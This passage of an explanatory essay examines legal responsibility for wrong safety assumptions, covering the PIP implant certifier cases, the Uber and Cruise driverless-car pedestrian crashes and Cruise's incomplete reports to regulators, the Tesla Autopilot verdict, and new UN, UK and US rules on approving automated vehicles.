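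TÜV Rheinland had examined the design file and audited PIP's quality system, as the EU directive of the time required. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit beforehand, which gave PIP's staff time to hide the industrial gel. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed on medical advice, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that if the auditors had looked at invoices and delivery notes, they would have seen that PIP was not using the approved gel.

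The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive required. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply with the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties. The Court also held that notified bodies exist partly to protect patients, but that national law governs when patients can claim compensation from them.

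Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because it found no evidence that should have made TÜV Rheinland suspicious. In February 2020, the court ruled on a health insurer's claim for the cost of removing implants. This time, however, it held that the rules on notified bodies protect individual patients and that a notified body that breaks them can owe compensation. It sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether TÜV Rheinland had broken them.

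In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment in 2015, but the country's highest civil court overturned the reversal in October 2018. The Paris Court of Appeal reheard the case and found in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Disputes continued over which women could claim and how much. In Germany, the courts dismissed Schmitt's claim, which concerned the same certifier's work for the same manufacturer under the same directive.

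PIP knew that its implants differed from the product described in the approved file, so it did not make a modelling error. TÜV Rheinland did wrongly assume that the factory was making the approved product, but PIP worked to keep it from finding out. The check that Schmitt wanted, comparing purchases of gel with the number of implants sold, is a good way to detect cheating. It would not detect an honest overestimate of how long the shell would last, because the invoices of a manufacturer that used the approved gel throughout would match its production.

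The Court's rule about warning signs is easier to apply to honest errors. If surgeons report far more ruptures than the manufacturer predicted, the certifier has evidence that the device may not comply, whether the cause is deceit or a mistaken calculation. The PIP cases give little guidance on how far a certifier must question a reasonable-looking assumption before such reports arrive. That depends on the wider duty of care of private assessors, which courts have examined more directly in a case about credit ratings. The PIP cases do show that when the manufacturer has no money left, injured people have a strong reason to sue whoever approved the product, even if the certifier's share of the fault was small.

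The EU replaced the directive with its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which introduced unannounced audits at least once every five years and required manufacturers to have enough financial cover for potential claims. Unannounced audits make it harder to hide fraud, such as the use of industrial gel in implants. Financial cover would do more for the victims of an honest error, because it can compensate them even if nobody noticed the mistake in time.

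## The Uber and Cruise crashes: what the driving software took for granted

A court can examine what the certifier of a pacemaker or a breast implant checked. Courts have often had much less to examine for driverless cars in the United States, because carmakers certify their own compliance with federal standards, and in 2018 none of those standards covered automated driving. Two crashes with pedestrians, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and in San Francisco in 2023, left unusually detailed public records. Both cars used machine learning to interpret their surroundings, and in both the software failed to track a person correctly. The rules and assumptions engineers had built around that software then made the result worse.

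### How Uber's software lost track of a pedestrian

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide, lit road, away from any crosswalk. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did.

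The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its recorded positions and the usual goal of objects with that label. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, that goal was normally to continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary.

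Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions. This happened to Herzberg again and again:

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two |
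| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg walked roughly 30 feet towards the car's lane during this time, but the software never predicted that she would cross it. By default, it did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only while it kept labelling the person a pedestrian, and it never labelled Herzberg as one.

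Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In a simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. Uber ran the simulation itself and knew which case the software had to pass, so the result is better evidence of what caused this crash than of how safe the new software is in general.

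### Why the car did not brake

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, because it often detected emergencies that weren't real and sudden braking is itself dangerous. Uber intended the delay to give the software time to check the hazard or the safety driver time to take over, but no alarm sounded when it began. If the software's maximum braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the car would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

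When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres away. Stopping in that distance from 43 mph requires braking at about 8.4 m/s². The software limited braking to 7 m/s², although police tests showed the car could average about 9 m/s² on that road.

The software could also increase its deceleration by only 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. By a rough calculation, removing the delay alone would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and raised the limit on braking increases from 5 to 20 m/s² per second. Together, those changes would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph, and most pedestrians survive being hit at that speed.

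The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's simulations assumed perfect sensors, but the British firm Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a test track with a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. Uber solved both technical problems within nine months of the crash.

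### What Uber assumed about its safety driver

Uber had no formal safety plan, so its safety model has to be inferred from its design and procedures. The main assumption was that an attentive driver would notice whatever the software missed and take over in time, much as Boeing had relied on pilots. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

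Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked up about one second before the impact.

Uber had reason to expect this. It rarely reviewed the video from its in-car cameras, yet between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. During the same period, it reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. Research on automation had long shown that people are poor at watching for rare failures and get worse as the failures become rarer. Investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash.

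The trained model mislabelled Herzberg, an error Uber should have expected from a system under development. In the safety model, Uber's engineers wrongly treated a new label as a new object, made too little allowance for people crossing away from crosswalks, and relied on the driver to make up for delayed braking. The company's organisation let these errors persist. Uber used motorised dummies to train its drivers to watch for jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Yet the company's engineers had largely left this hazard out of the software, and Uber had no safety department to notice the mismatch.

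### Who answered for Herzberg's death

No authority had approved Uber's system. Arizona did not require an application to test a self-driving car with a person inside, and the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) only invited companies to submit safety reports. Uber submitted one in November 2018, eight months after the crash.

The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by drugs. The agency does not decide legal fault, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

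In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber reached a confidential settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state, and in 2020 the company agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer.

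The only person convicted was Vasquez, whose attention Uber had relied on. She broke a clear rule, and holding her responsible was reasonable. But Uber designed the braking delay and removed the second operator, and no court decided whether those decisions were negligent.

### How a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian

Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), ran cars with no one at the wheel. After the San Francisco crash, it commissioned two reviews and filed them with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the car.

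On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. A human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and carried her for 1.7 seconds before she fell into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled, and the police later judged that driver most at fault.

The Cruise car could hardly have avoided hitting her once she fell. It would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But the car had been tracking the woman and the Nissan, and it still sped up from 17.6 to 19.1 mph after they collided. Some human drivers would have braked when they saw that collision. Exponent did not estimate how much an earlier slowdown would have reduced her injuries.

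The car began braking a quarter of a second before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph. One of its front wheels ran over her. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second.

Cruise's software decided what to do after a collision partly based on where on the car the impact occurred. Just before this impact, the lidar sensors that supplied the position detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software wrongly placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision, so it tried to pull over out of traffic instead of making an emergency stop and staying there, as it would have done after a frontal collision.

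The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but an error in its map kept the software from recognising this. It drove forward about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but did not identify or track them. The car began its final stop because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. It came to rest 8.8 seconds after hitting her.

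Cruise used a trained model to predict how people and vehicles would move, and the model did not predict that the woman would enter the car's lane. The software also lost track of her as she fell. Cruise blacked out much of Exponent's technical analysis before publishing it, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the tracking relied on machine learning. After a collision, the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable person, so the changes in how it classified her did not cause the dragging.

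The safety model wrongly treated pulling over as safe after an apparent side collision. That assumption was reasonable only if the software had located the impact correctly and nobody was under the car. According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise had removed the driver without giving the car an adequate substitute for that check.

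### What Cruise told the regulators

The organisational failure that Quinn Emanuel documented came after the crash. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. Senior staff discussed this in meetings at 6:00 and 6:45. Later that morning, Cruise employees met NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and in each meeting they played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging. Poor internet connections probably kept the officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud.

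NHTSA received the video file that day, but the DMV had to wait ten days. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The company had made a paralegal mainly responsible for preparing them. Its leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the initial collision, and they kept showing journalists a shortened video after they knew what it omitted.

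The law firm Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and bad judgement but no proof that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. It interviewed 88 employees and contractors but none of the regulators' officials. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included GM, and that its report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. That admission is hard to reconcile with a series of innocent mistakes.

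Much of the public discussion had the same emphasis. The engineer Koopman (2024) observes that much of the 109-page report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel is about "who knew what, and who said what to whom, when". Quinn Emanuel left the safety of the cars to engineers, and Exponent did not review Cruise's wider safety systems or culture, so neither report explains why nobody at Cruise had asked what the car would do with a person underneath it.

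### What the penalties were for

Unlike Uber in Arizona, Cruise held permits from the DMV to operate driverless cars on public roads and from the California Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. To get a DMV deployment permit, a manufacturer had to certify that it had tested its vehicles and was satisfied that they were safe. The DMV reviewed the application but did not independently certify the software or the assumptions behind it.

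| Consequence for Cruise | Reason |
|---|---|
| DMV suspended its driverless permits, October 2023 | Unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information |
| Recall of 950 cars, November 2023 | Design |
| $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission, 2024 | Incomplete reporting |
| $1.5 million to NHTSA, 2024 | Incomplete reporting |
| $500,000 criminal fine, 2024 | False report |

The fines total about $2.1 million, all for failures in reporting. Regulators responded to the design mainly by requiring changes. The recall notice NHTSA published describes the fault as the car trying to pull over when it shouldn't, which could happen after it hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. NHTSA had also opened a broader investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, after two reported crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in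 crosswalks.

The suspension harmed Cruise far more than the fines did. Cruise acknowledged that the DMV had acted partly because the company failed to disclose the dragging. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a self-inflicted wound, but the DMV had also found the cars unsafe to operate, so it might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had told it everything on the first morning.

There is good reason to punish incomplete reporting severely, because a regulator that relies on a company's own safety claims can correct a false assumption only if it learns how that assumption failed. But if fines only punish incomplete reporting, a company that promptly and fully disclosed the same dragging might not be fined. It would still face a recall and a claim from the injured person. News reports put Cruise's settlement with the woman at between $8 million and $12 million.

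Cruise's managers lost their jobs but faced no criminal charges. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned, nine executives were dismissed and the company laid off 24% of its staff. Most of the laid-off staff presumably had nothing to do with the software's response to collisions or the reports to NHTSA. GM paid no fine of its own, but as the main owner it bore most of the financial loss. In December 2024 it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since 2016. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was probably only part of the reason.

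### Benavides v. Tesla: dividing fault with an inattentive driver

A Miami jury considered how much responsibility a manufacturer bears when it relies on a driver who stops paying attention, a question no court had decided in the Uber case. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control speed, but the driver must supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

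Angulo and the Benavides family argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had done too little to keep them attentive, and had given inadequate warnings. Tesla replied that McGee alone was to blame. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control, and he accepted that he should have been watching the road. But he testified that he had expected the car to brake if there was something in front of it.

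On 1 August 2025, the jury found that Tesla had sold a defective car and failed to give adequate warnings. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla owed about $243 million in total.

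Uber had more control over its driver than Tesla had over McGee, because it employed Vasquez, trained her and had a camera pointed at her. Tesla sold its cars to the public, but it could have limited where Autopilot worked or monitored drivers more closely. The verdict against Tesla shows that a driver's obvious carelessness does not necessarily excuse a manufacturer whose safety model depends on that driver's attention. It gives other carmakers little guidance on how much monitoring is enough, because the jury did not explain how it arrived at 33%.

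In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict and refused Tesla's request for a new trial. Tesla had said after the verdict that it would appeal.

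## Approving driverless cars: the UN regulation and the UK Automated Vehicles Act

No authority had examined Uber's assumptions before one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg, and Cruise had certified its own cars. The European Union, Japan and many other places instead require *type approval*, in which a public authority must approve a vehicle's design before anyone may sell the vehicle. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted rules for approving self-driving cars. An authority that applies them will judge the manufacturer's safety case, including its assumptions. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to take responsibility for each self-driving car, and makes it a crime to give the authorities false safety information. An earlier UK law determines who pays first after a crash.

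### What the engineering standards require

Manufacturers prepare for approval largely by following voluntary standards. One of these, ISO 26262, covers *functional safety*, which concerns harm from faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the driver could avoid that harm. These ratings determine how rigorous the development must be, from level A to level D, the strictest.

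If a fault could kill someone during everyday driving and fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm, the engineers must work to level D. If they assume that at least 99% of drivers could avoid it, level B is enough. Boeing made the same kind of assumption about pilots when it rated an MCAS malfunction as "major". The makers of a car with nobody at the wheel cannot assume that a driver will prevent the harm.

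ISO 26262 also allows a supplier to develop a part before knowing which car it will go into. The supplier must write down its assumptions about the car, and the carmaker must confirm that they are true. A similar rule would have helped with the runway detector only if its developer had thought to include an assumption about snow.

The software in Uber's car delayed braking by one second, as its engineers intended, so the delay was not a fault. ISO 21448 covers this kind of harm, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard's scope as performance limitations and foreseeable misuse. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are harmful and whether they are known. They can redesign the car to handle a known harmful scenario, or keep the car out of it. For unknown ones, they can only keep searching, on roads and in simulation, until they have evidence that few remain.

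Collecting that evidence takes a lot of driving. To show with 95% confidence that a car meets fewer than one harmful surprise in 10 million kilometres, a company would have to drive about 30 million kilometres without meeting any. If the company then moves the cars to a snowier city, much of that evidence no longer applies.

*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for highly automated cars. UL 4600, first published in 2020, adds a safety case for the whole system, including the company's processes and the infrastructure the car depends on. Someone independent of the development team must assess it, though that person may work for the same company.

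UL 4600 also calls for *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show when a claim in the safety case is false. Suppose the safety case assumes that the camera network misses one pedestrian in a hundred. The company can count how often the radar finds a pedestrian the camera network missed. If it counts 25 misses among 1,000 pedestrians instead of about 10, the assumption is almost certainly wrong, because the chance of so many misses at the assumed rate is below one in 10,000. The company could learn this before anyone was hurt, but the count leaves out people both sensors missed.

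More general indicators can also give warning. The European Commission tested some on a data set of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A falling distance shows that something is wrong but not which assumption failed.

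None of these standards assigns legal liability. A court may treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, but it can still find that a compliant company was careless.

### The UN regulation and its American counterpart

The UN forum adopted two texts with nearly the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval under a 1958 treaty and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) calls global technical regulations non-binding templates. A country that votes for one must start a domestic process to consider it and explain in writing if it decides not to use it, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

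Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the text on 30 July. The regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest likely date is the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had given an estimate of about one month. A country that objects, or gives notice that it will not apply the regulation yet, will not be bound when the regulation takes effect.

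Under both texts, an automated car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must pose no unreasonable risk. The forum relied less on fixed tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's own processes and evidence, as a Japanese official explained in a session that GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records. The main duties are these:

| Duty | Where it appears | What it means for assumptions |
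|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Section 5 of the global regulation, section 7 of No. 185 | The manufacturer must manage risks throughout the car's life, and auditors check how it does so |
| Credible simulation | Paragraph 5.2.1 of the January 2026 draft of the global regulation | The manufacturer must show what its simulations can and cannot reproduce |
| Safety case | Paragraph 5.3 of the global regulation, 7.3 of No. 185 | The manufacturer must support each claim with argument and evidence |
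| Reporting from the road | Thresholds in Annex 4 of the January draft | The authority learns of serious events after approval |

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the manufacturer must also describe the operational design domain, including roads, weather, lighting and other traffic. If the wet-road car had gone through this process, its maker would have had to state whether it was meant to drive in the rain. The authority could then have asked for braking tests on wet roads.

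The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, objects that nobody has defined how well a competent and careful driver drives. The objection is sound, because the UN experts' draft guidance leaves each manufacturer to explain how it determined and applied this standard. A company could compare its car with average drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, or with alert drivers in good conditions. This choice is an assumption, and an authority that accepts a comparison with worse drivers will approve a less safe car.

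The Alliance also considers the simulation rules too prescriptive because they cover the qualifications of the people who run the simulations. It adds that the rules set no clear point at which a company has validated enough. But there is no agreed numerical test for a good simulation, so an authority has to look at how the company built it and who did the work, even though an expert can still build a bad one.

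Once cars are on the road, manufacturers must promptly notify the authority of critical events, follow up with short-term reports on critical and other significant events, and report periodically on wider trends. The Alliance fears that the injury threshold would count someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy as injured. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, wants more detail, such as whether the car was outside its operational design domain and how far the fleet had driven. Both would help to identify a false assumption. Ten crashes in a million kilometres is a rate a thousand times higher than ten in a billion, and a crash outside the approved conditions raises the question of how the car came to be there.

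In a September 2026 paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK pointed out that some requirements in sections 6 and 7 of Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision in section 8, which covers assessment, and that some assessments have no matching requirement. A manufacturer could break a rule that no assessor had clear instructions to check, and after a crash the manufacturer and the assessor could each say that the other should have raised the problem.

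Another UK paper considers whether a supplier could get approval for a driving system separately from the car. Assessors would then not have to repeat their work for every vehicle, but the paper warns that companies might withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility would be unclear. The runway detector in the aviation example had the same problem. Japan has raised another difficulty with *end-to-end* systems, in which one trained model does the whole driving task. Investigators may struggle to establish why such a car crashed, and therefore whether an assumption was false.

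The forum is due to vote on official guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The regulation could be in force before then, so the first applicants and authorities may have to interpret these passages without it.

### What a manufacturer must document about a simulation

The EU already has detailed rules on simulated evidence. Regulation 2022/1426, which the European Commission adopted in August 2022 and amended in March 2026, governs type approval of fully automated vehicles. Part 4 of its Annex III covers the *virtual toolchain*, the models and software a manufacturer uses to simulate its car.

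The manufacturer must justify the assumptions behind the toolchain and explain how they limit what it can show. Here is what that might look like for a simulated emergency stop from 20 metres per second in the rain, with invented figures:

| What the manufacturer documents | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumptions and the limits they create | The tyres have at least 3 mm of tread, so the results do not cover more worn tyres |
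| Source, quality and coverage of the data | Brake tests on two road surfaces at three water depths |
| Software checks and numerical errors | Halving the time step changes the stopping distance by less than 1 cm |
| Sensitivity to each input | 10% less grip adds about 4 metres |
| Agreement with physical tests | The simulated car stops in 38 metres and the real one in 40 |
| Remaining uncertainty | The true distance could be 4 metres longer than the simulation predicts |

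The manufacturer must also justify the difference it tolerates between simulation and reality. For example, an error of 2 metres is harmless if the car normally stops 10 metres short of an obstacle, but not if it stops 1 metre short. The manufacturer must describe its staff's experience. It must also describe how it tracks versions of the simulation, so that it doesn't validate one version and use another for its safety case.

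How closely the authority examines a simulation depends on how much the manufacturer relies on it and how serious an error would be. The FDA uses nearly the same criteria for medical devices. The assessor audits the documents and may test the simulation toolchain. If the simulated and physical results do not match well enough, the assessor can ask the manufacturer to repeat the tests. The authority also audits the manufacturer's safety management system, examines its hazard analysis, and has the car tested on a track and on the road. The Commission's science service, the JRC, has published guidance on interpreting the regulation, with an appendix on assessing simulation toolchains.

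This is close to an assumption register, and it would make responsibility easier to trace. If a car that later crashed had tyres with 2 mm of tread, investigators could see that the manufacturer had disclosed the limit and that the authority had accepted it. They could ask who was supposed to keep cars with worn tyres off wet roads. If the manufacturer had not mentioned tread, investigators could ask why the sensitivity analysis had missed it. But that analysis covers only the inputs in the simulation, so a manufacturer can follow every step and still leave out a factor that nobody considered.

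### Who answers under the UK Act

The Automated Vehicles Act divides responsibility among several parties before any crash happens. A car may drive itself only if the government has authorised it as able to travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road. The government must set safety principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

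Each authorised car must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, normally the manufacturer or the software developer. This company must be of good repute and have enough money to do the job. It has general responsibility for ensuring that the car still meets the self-driving test. It therefore remains responsible if traffic wears a road smooth and the car's braking figure becomes wrong, even if the figure was right on the day of approval.

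A person who sits in the car and can take over is the *user-in-charge*. While the car drives itself, this person is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. The immunity ends if the car asks the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. The user-in-charge is still responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. A car that may travel without such a person needs a licensed operator to oversee it. These rules would not have protected the person in the driver's seat of Uber's car in Arizona, because the car was still under test and the immunity does not cover tests that rely on a safety driver. If the rules had applied there and the car had been fully authorised, prosecutors could not have charged that person for failing to watch the road.

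Victims get compensation through an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay the injured person, who does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. It can reduce the payment if the injured person was partly to blame, and it can limit what it owes a policyholder who failed to install a software update they knew was critical to safety.

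After the wet-road crash, the insurer would therefore have to find out who chose 8 m/s², rather than the pedestrian. The insurer has the money, the lawyers and often data from similar crashes. Some disputes would remain because the law does not spell out when a self-driving car has "caused" an accident. An insurer might resist paying, for example, if the car hit someone whom no human driver could have avoided.

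Most of these arrangements are not yet operating. The 2018 rules on insurers have been in force since April 2021, but they apply only to cars that the government has recognised as self-driving, and recognition will depend on authorisation under the 2024 Act. Most of that Act takes effect only when ministers make further regulations. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) reported in July that the detailed rules on authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring still had to be developed. Ministers aim to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027. Until the authorisation rules exist, the offences described below have little practical effect.

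### Whether an honest mistake is a crime

Sections 24 to 27 of the Automated Vehicles Act concern information relevant to vehicle safety. Under section 24, a company commits an offence if it gives the authorities information that is false or misleading in an important respect, or withholds information it has a duty to provide. Prosecutors do not have to prove that it meant to deceive. The company has a defence if it proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to avoid the offence.

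An honest but wrong assumption can therefore fall within section 24, and much depends on how the company words it. No court has interpreted the section, so these outcomes for the braking example are only probable:

| What the company tells the authority | Probable result |
|---|---|
| "We assume 8 m/s², based on tests on dry roads" | No offence, because the statement is true and discloses its basis |
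| "The car brakes at 8 m/s² in all approved conditions", after careful tests in rain that missed one unusual surface | The statement is false, but the company has a good defence |
| The same statement, without any tests in rain | The statement is false, and the defence will probably fail |
| The same statement, when a test in rain had shown 5 m/s² | An offence, and the defence is hopeless if managers knew of the test |

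A company is safest if it labels its assumptions and shows the evidence for them. If it simply wrote "we assume" before every claim, the authority could refuse to authorise the car for lack of evidence, and a court might not accept the wording either. In contract cases, English courts have long held that people who state an opinion about something they know well imply that they have reasonable grounds for it. The courts might apply the same reasoning to a company's estimate of its own car's braking.

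Due diligence can be easier for a large company to show than it sounds. In 1971, the House of Lords allowed the supermarket chain Tesco to use a similar defence over a misleading price. Tesco had a proper system for checking prices, and the mistake was made by a store manager, whom the court did not consider part of the company's directing mind. A carmaker could likewise argue that it had a good system for reviewing test results and that one engineer failed to pass a result on.

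The Act counters this partly by making individuals liable. Each company must nominate a person responsible for the information it provides. That person can be prosecuted along with the company, and so can senior managers who agreed to the offence or knowingly allowed it. The basic offence carries up to two years in prison, and the version linked to a death or serious injury carries up to 14. In the 737 MAX case, no individual answered for the hazard assessment because each person knew only some of the facts. A nominated person has a strong reason to gather all the facts.

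These offences are meant to punish conduct like Cruise's incomplete crash reports. The decision to pull over after an apparent side collision probably would not be an offence if Cruise had described it accurately. The authorities could still act against the company for the car's behaviour, without proving dishonesty. They can suspend or withdraw an authorisation if a car no longer meets the self-driving test, order the company to correct a problem, and fine it. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate crashes to learn from them, not to assign blame. Engineers may be more willing to tell these inspectors about a doubtful assumption than to tell the police.

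### Self-certification and recall in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no authority approves a car before sale. The law requires federal safety standards to be objective, so that a company can test whether its cars comply. A manufacturer may not issue a certificate if it would have reason to know, using reasonable care, that the certificate was false. This resembles the British defence of due diligence, but the certificate covers much less. The manufacturer certifies only that the car meets the federal standards, none of which yet covers how an automated system drives.

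Such a certificate can establish little, as the brake standard for passenger cars shows. One of its main tests requires a car to stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres on a dry road with good grip. This takes an average deceleration of about 5.5 m/s² over the whole distance, less than the 6.7 m/s² that the braking proof requires. A company could therefore truthfully certify that a car meets the standard when its separate proof about stopping for obstacles was wrong even on a dry road.

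The regulator, NHTSA, acts mainly after cars are sold. If a car has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, the manufacturer must notify owners and fix it for free. NHTSA does not have to show that anyone was careless or gave false information, so a recall, such as Cruise's after the San Francisco crash, works well for honest mistakes. But someone usually has to be hurt, or nearly hurt, before NHTSA learns that an assumption was false. Since 2021, it has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated systems.

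Some American rules may move closer to the UN's. NHTSA asked for comments on the draft global regulation in January 2026, and in July it began collecting comments for new voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own law. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants to keep self-certification and argues that outside reviewers cannot remove the subjective judgement from a safety case. But Consumer Reports argues that without independent review, safety cases would become "unreviewed self-attestations".

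Consumer Reports has the better argument. Two reviewers may disagree about a safety case, but a reviewer who asks for the wet-road tests can still find a missing result that the company's engineers overlooked. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme that would have included independent assessments of companies' safety processes. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA has since withdrawn the proposal. The comment period for the new guidance runs until 31 July 2027, and even the final version will not oblige manufacturers to let outsiders examine their assumptions.

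## Standard & Poor's: an assessor held liable for a wrong number

An independent reviewer may adopt an applicant's false assumption instead of catching it. Courts have seldom had to decide whether this was careless, and the clearest decision concerns a financial product. In 2012, the Federal Court of Australia held the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) liable to investors for a rating that rested on a wrong figure. Three appeal judges upheld the decision in 2014. It was apparently the first judgment against a rating agency for negligence and misleading conduct, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest* (2015).

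The arrangement resembled certification, although the case involved no machine learning and no injuries. A bank designed a product and hired S&P to assess it. S&P used a computer model to estimate how often the product would fail, and people who had never dealt with S&P bought the product because of the result. The trial judge examined the model's assumptions one at a time.

### The notes and the model behind their rating

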